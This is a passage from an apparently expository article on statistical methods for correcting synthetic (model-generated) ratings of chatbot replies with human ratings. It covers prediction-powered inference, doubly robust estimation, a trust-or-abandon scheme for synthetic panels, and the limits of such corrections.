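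They also compared two ways to use 50 interviews per question. Asking 50 people every question and pooling their answers with the model's was equivalent to having 81 respondents. Asking 100 people half the questions, and using those answers to help the model predict the rest, was equivalent to having 72. An evaluator who needs an estimate for each reply should therefore probably get a few human ratings of every reply instead of many ratings of half of them.

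### When the human raters are unrepresentative

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the human ratings are a random sample of the ratings the evaluator wants to know about. If the same five people rate all 200 replies, the method corrects the synthetic ratings towards their views. It also fails if the raters are younger than the chatbot's users, or if people who dislike upsetting content drop out.

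The doubly robust estimator of Guerdan and colleagues allows for both problems. It first trains a prediction model on the human ratings, using the rater's characteristics, the content and the persona's rating. It then averages the predictions over the target population and adds a weighted average of the prediction errors:

mean of predictions over the target + mean of weight × (Y − prediction) over the human sample

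A rating's weight is the frequency of that combination of rater type and content type in the target divided by its frequency in the sample, then divided by the probability that such a rater finishes the task. Ratings from people who are underrepresented in the sample or likely to drop out therefore count more.

In the earlier example, 60% of younger people and 30% of older people find a reply offensive. If the target population is half younger and half older, the true figure is 45%. Suppose the human sample is 80% younger people, and a poor prediction model predicts 50% for everyone. The prediction is 10 points too low for younger people, whose weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and 20 points too high for older people, whose weight is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The correction is 0.8 × 0.625 × 10 − 0.2 × 2.5 × 20 = −5 points, which gives an estimate of 45%. Without the weights, the correction would be +4 points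 and the estimate 54%. If the predictions had been right, the errors would have averaged zero in each age group, and wrong weights would not have biased the estimate. The method is called doubly robust because it works if either the predictions or the weights are good enough.

Guerdan and colleagues tested it on conversations from DICES and from PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. They made the human sample differ from the target in content and demographics, and removed some ratings to imitate dropout. The table gives average results over many such conditions. Error is in rating points, on a scale of 1 to 100 for PRISM and 1 to 4 for DICES. Coverage is how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true value. RePPI is a recalibrated version of PPI++.

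| Method | PRISM error | PRISM coverage | DICES error | DICES coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings alone | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Persona ratings alone | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| PPI++ | 1.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| RePPI | 0.63 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

The standard correction gave narrow intervals that almost never contained the true value. The doubly robust intervals were up to three times as wide but contained it much more often, although their coverage on DICES was 86%, short of the intended 95%.

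These tests are partly artificial. The "human" ratings for PRISM came from GPT-5, and the persona ratings were mostly human or GPT-5 ratings with controlled errors added. The tests show that the method can handle samples skewed in known ways, but not that it can handle every real rater pool. The method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike, whether they are in the sample or the target population. Paid raters who read offensive text every day may be less easily shocked than users of the same age, gender and education, and reweighting by those characteristics would not reveal the difference.

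### Trust, correct or walk away

Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, propose a scheme for deciding whether to use synthetic answers as they are, correct them or abandon them. Their examples come from consumer research. Like survey methodologists, they separate errors in the answers from errors in who is represented, which are the only ones that reweighting can correct. The scheme runs its checks in order of cost:

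1. Compare the synthetic profiles with those of real customers. If matching the customers would leave less than 1% of the panel's effective size, walk away.
2. Put the same questions to several models and compare how they rank the subgroups. If any two rankings correlate below 0.5, walk away.
3. Survey some real people and calculate, within each subgroup, the slope of human answers on synthetic ones. A slope of 1 means that the human answers rise by one point for each point in the synthetic answers. Trust requires a slope between 0.5 and 1.5.
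4. Before correcting, check that there is a complete record of everyone invited to the survey, including those who didn't answer.

The first two checks need no human answers, so they can only rule a panel out. It makes sense to use agreement between models only in this way, because models share too many errors for their agreement to justify trust. A verdict of "trust" applies only to one model version and one kind of question, and only for now.

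The slope test is less convincing, because a synthetic rater that is 20 points too high for everyone still has a perfect slope of 1. The paper is also inconsistent about slopes outside the range, recommending correction in one place and abandoning the synthetic ratings in another. With unlimited synthetic ratings, the slope equals the best weight λ in tuned rectification. The average figures for the European Social Survey personas imply a slope of about 0.3, so the test, applied strictly, would reject them. Tuned rectification would instead give them a weight of about 0.3 and gain a little precision.

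The fourth check addresses a more serious problem, which is that people's decision to answer may depend on what their answer would be. Tigre and Souto also use a doubly robust estimator. In their simulations, its error stayed below 0.03 when the decision depended only on recorded characteristics and one of the estimator's two models was right. When the decision depended on the answer itself, the error was about 0.23, and at most 0.2% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. In safety rating, this would happen if the people most hurt by a reply were the ones who closed the page. A record of invitations shows how many people left, but not how they would have rated the reply.

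### What correction cannot repair

No method can measure a synthetic rater's error for a group with no human ratings. If nobody over 65 has rated anything, weighting can't represent them, and any correction has to assume that the model's error for them matches its error for another group. Recruiting a few members of a small group helps only a little, since even a correlation of 0.6 between synthetic and human ratings makes 20 human ratings as informative as 31.

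Correcting the overall mean can make a subgroup's estimate worse. When Krsteski and colleagues shifted all the synthetic answers about diet to match the corrected average, the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. An evaluator who wants subgroup means has to correct each one with that group's own ratings.

Rectification also leaves the individual synthetic ratings unchanged. An evaluator can correct a full distribution by applying the formula separately to the share of people who choose each answer, but the corrected shares don't show which person would choose which answer. An accurate average doesn't help a developer who needs training labels or a personalised filter. Correlations between items need a separate correction, based on people who rated both items.

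Finally, faults in the human ratings carry over into the corrected estimate. Some DICES raters, for example, judged the user's behaviour instead of the reply. If a synthetic rater had judged only the reply, rectification would count the difference as the model's error and move the estimate towards the mistaken human ratings.
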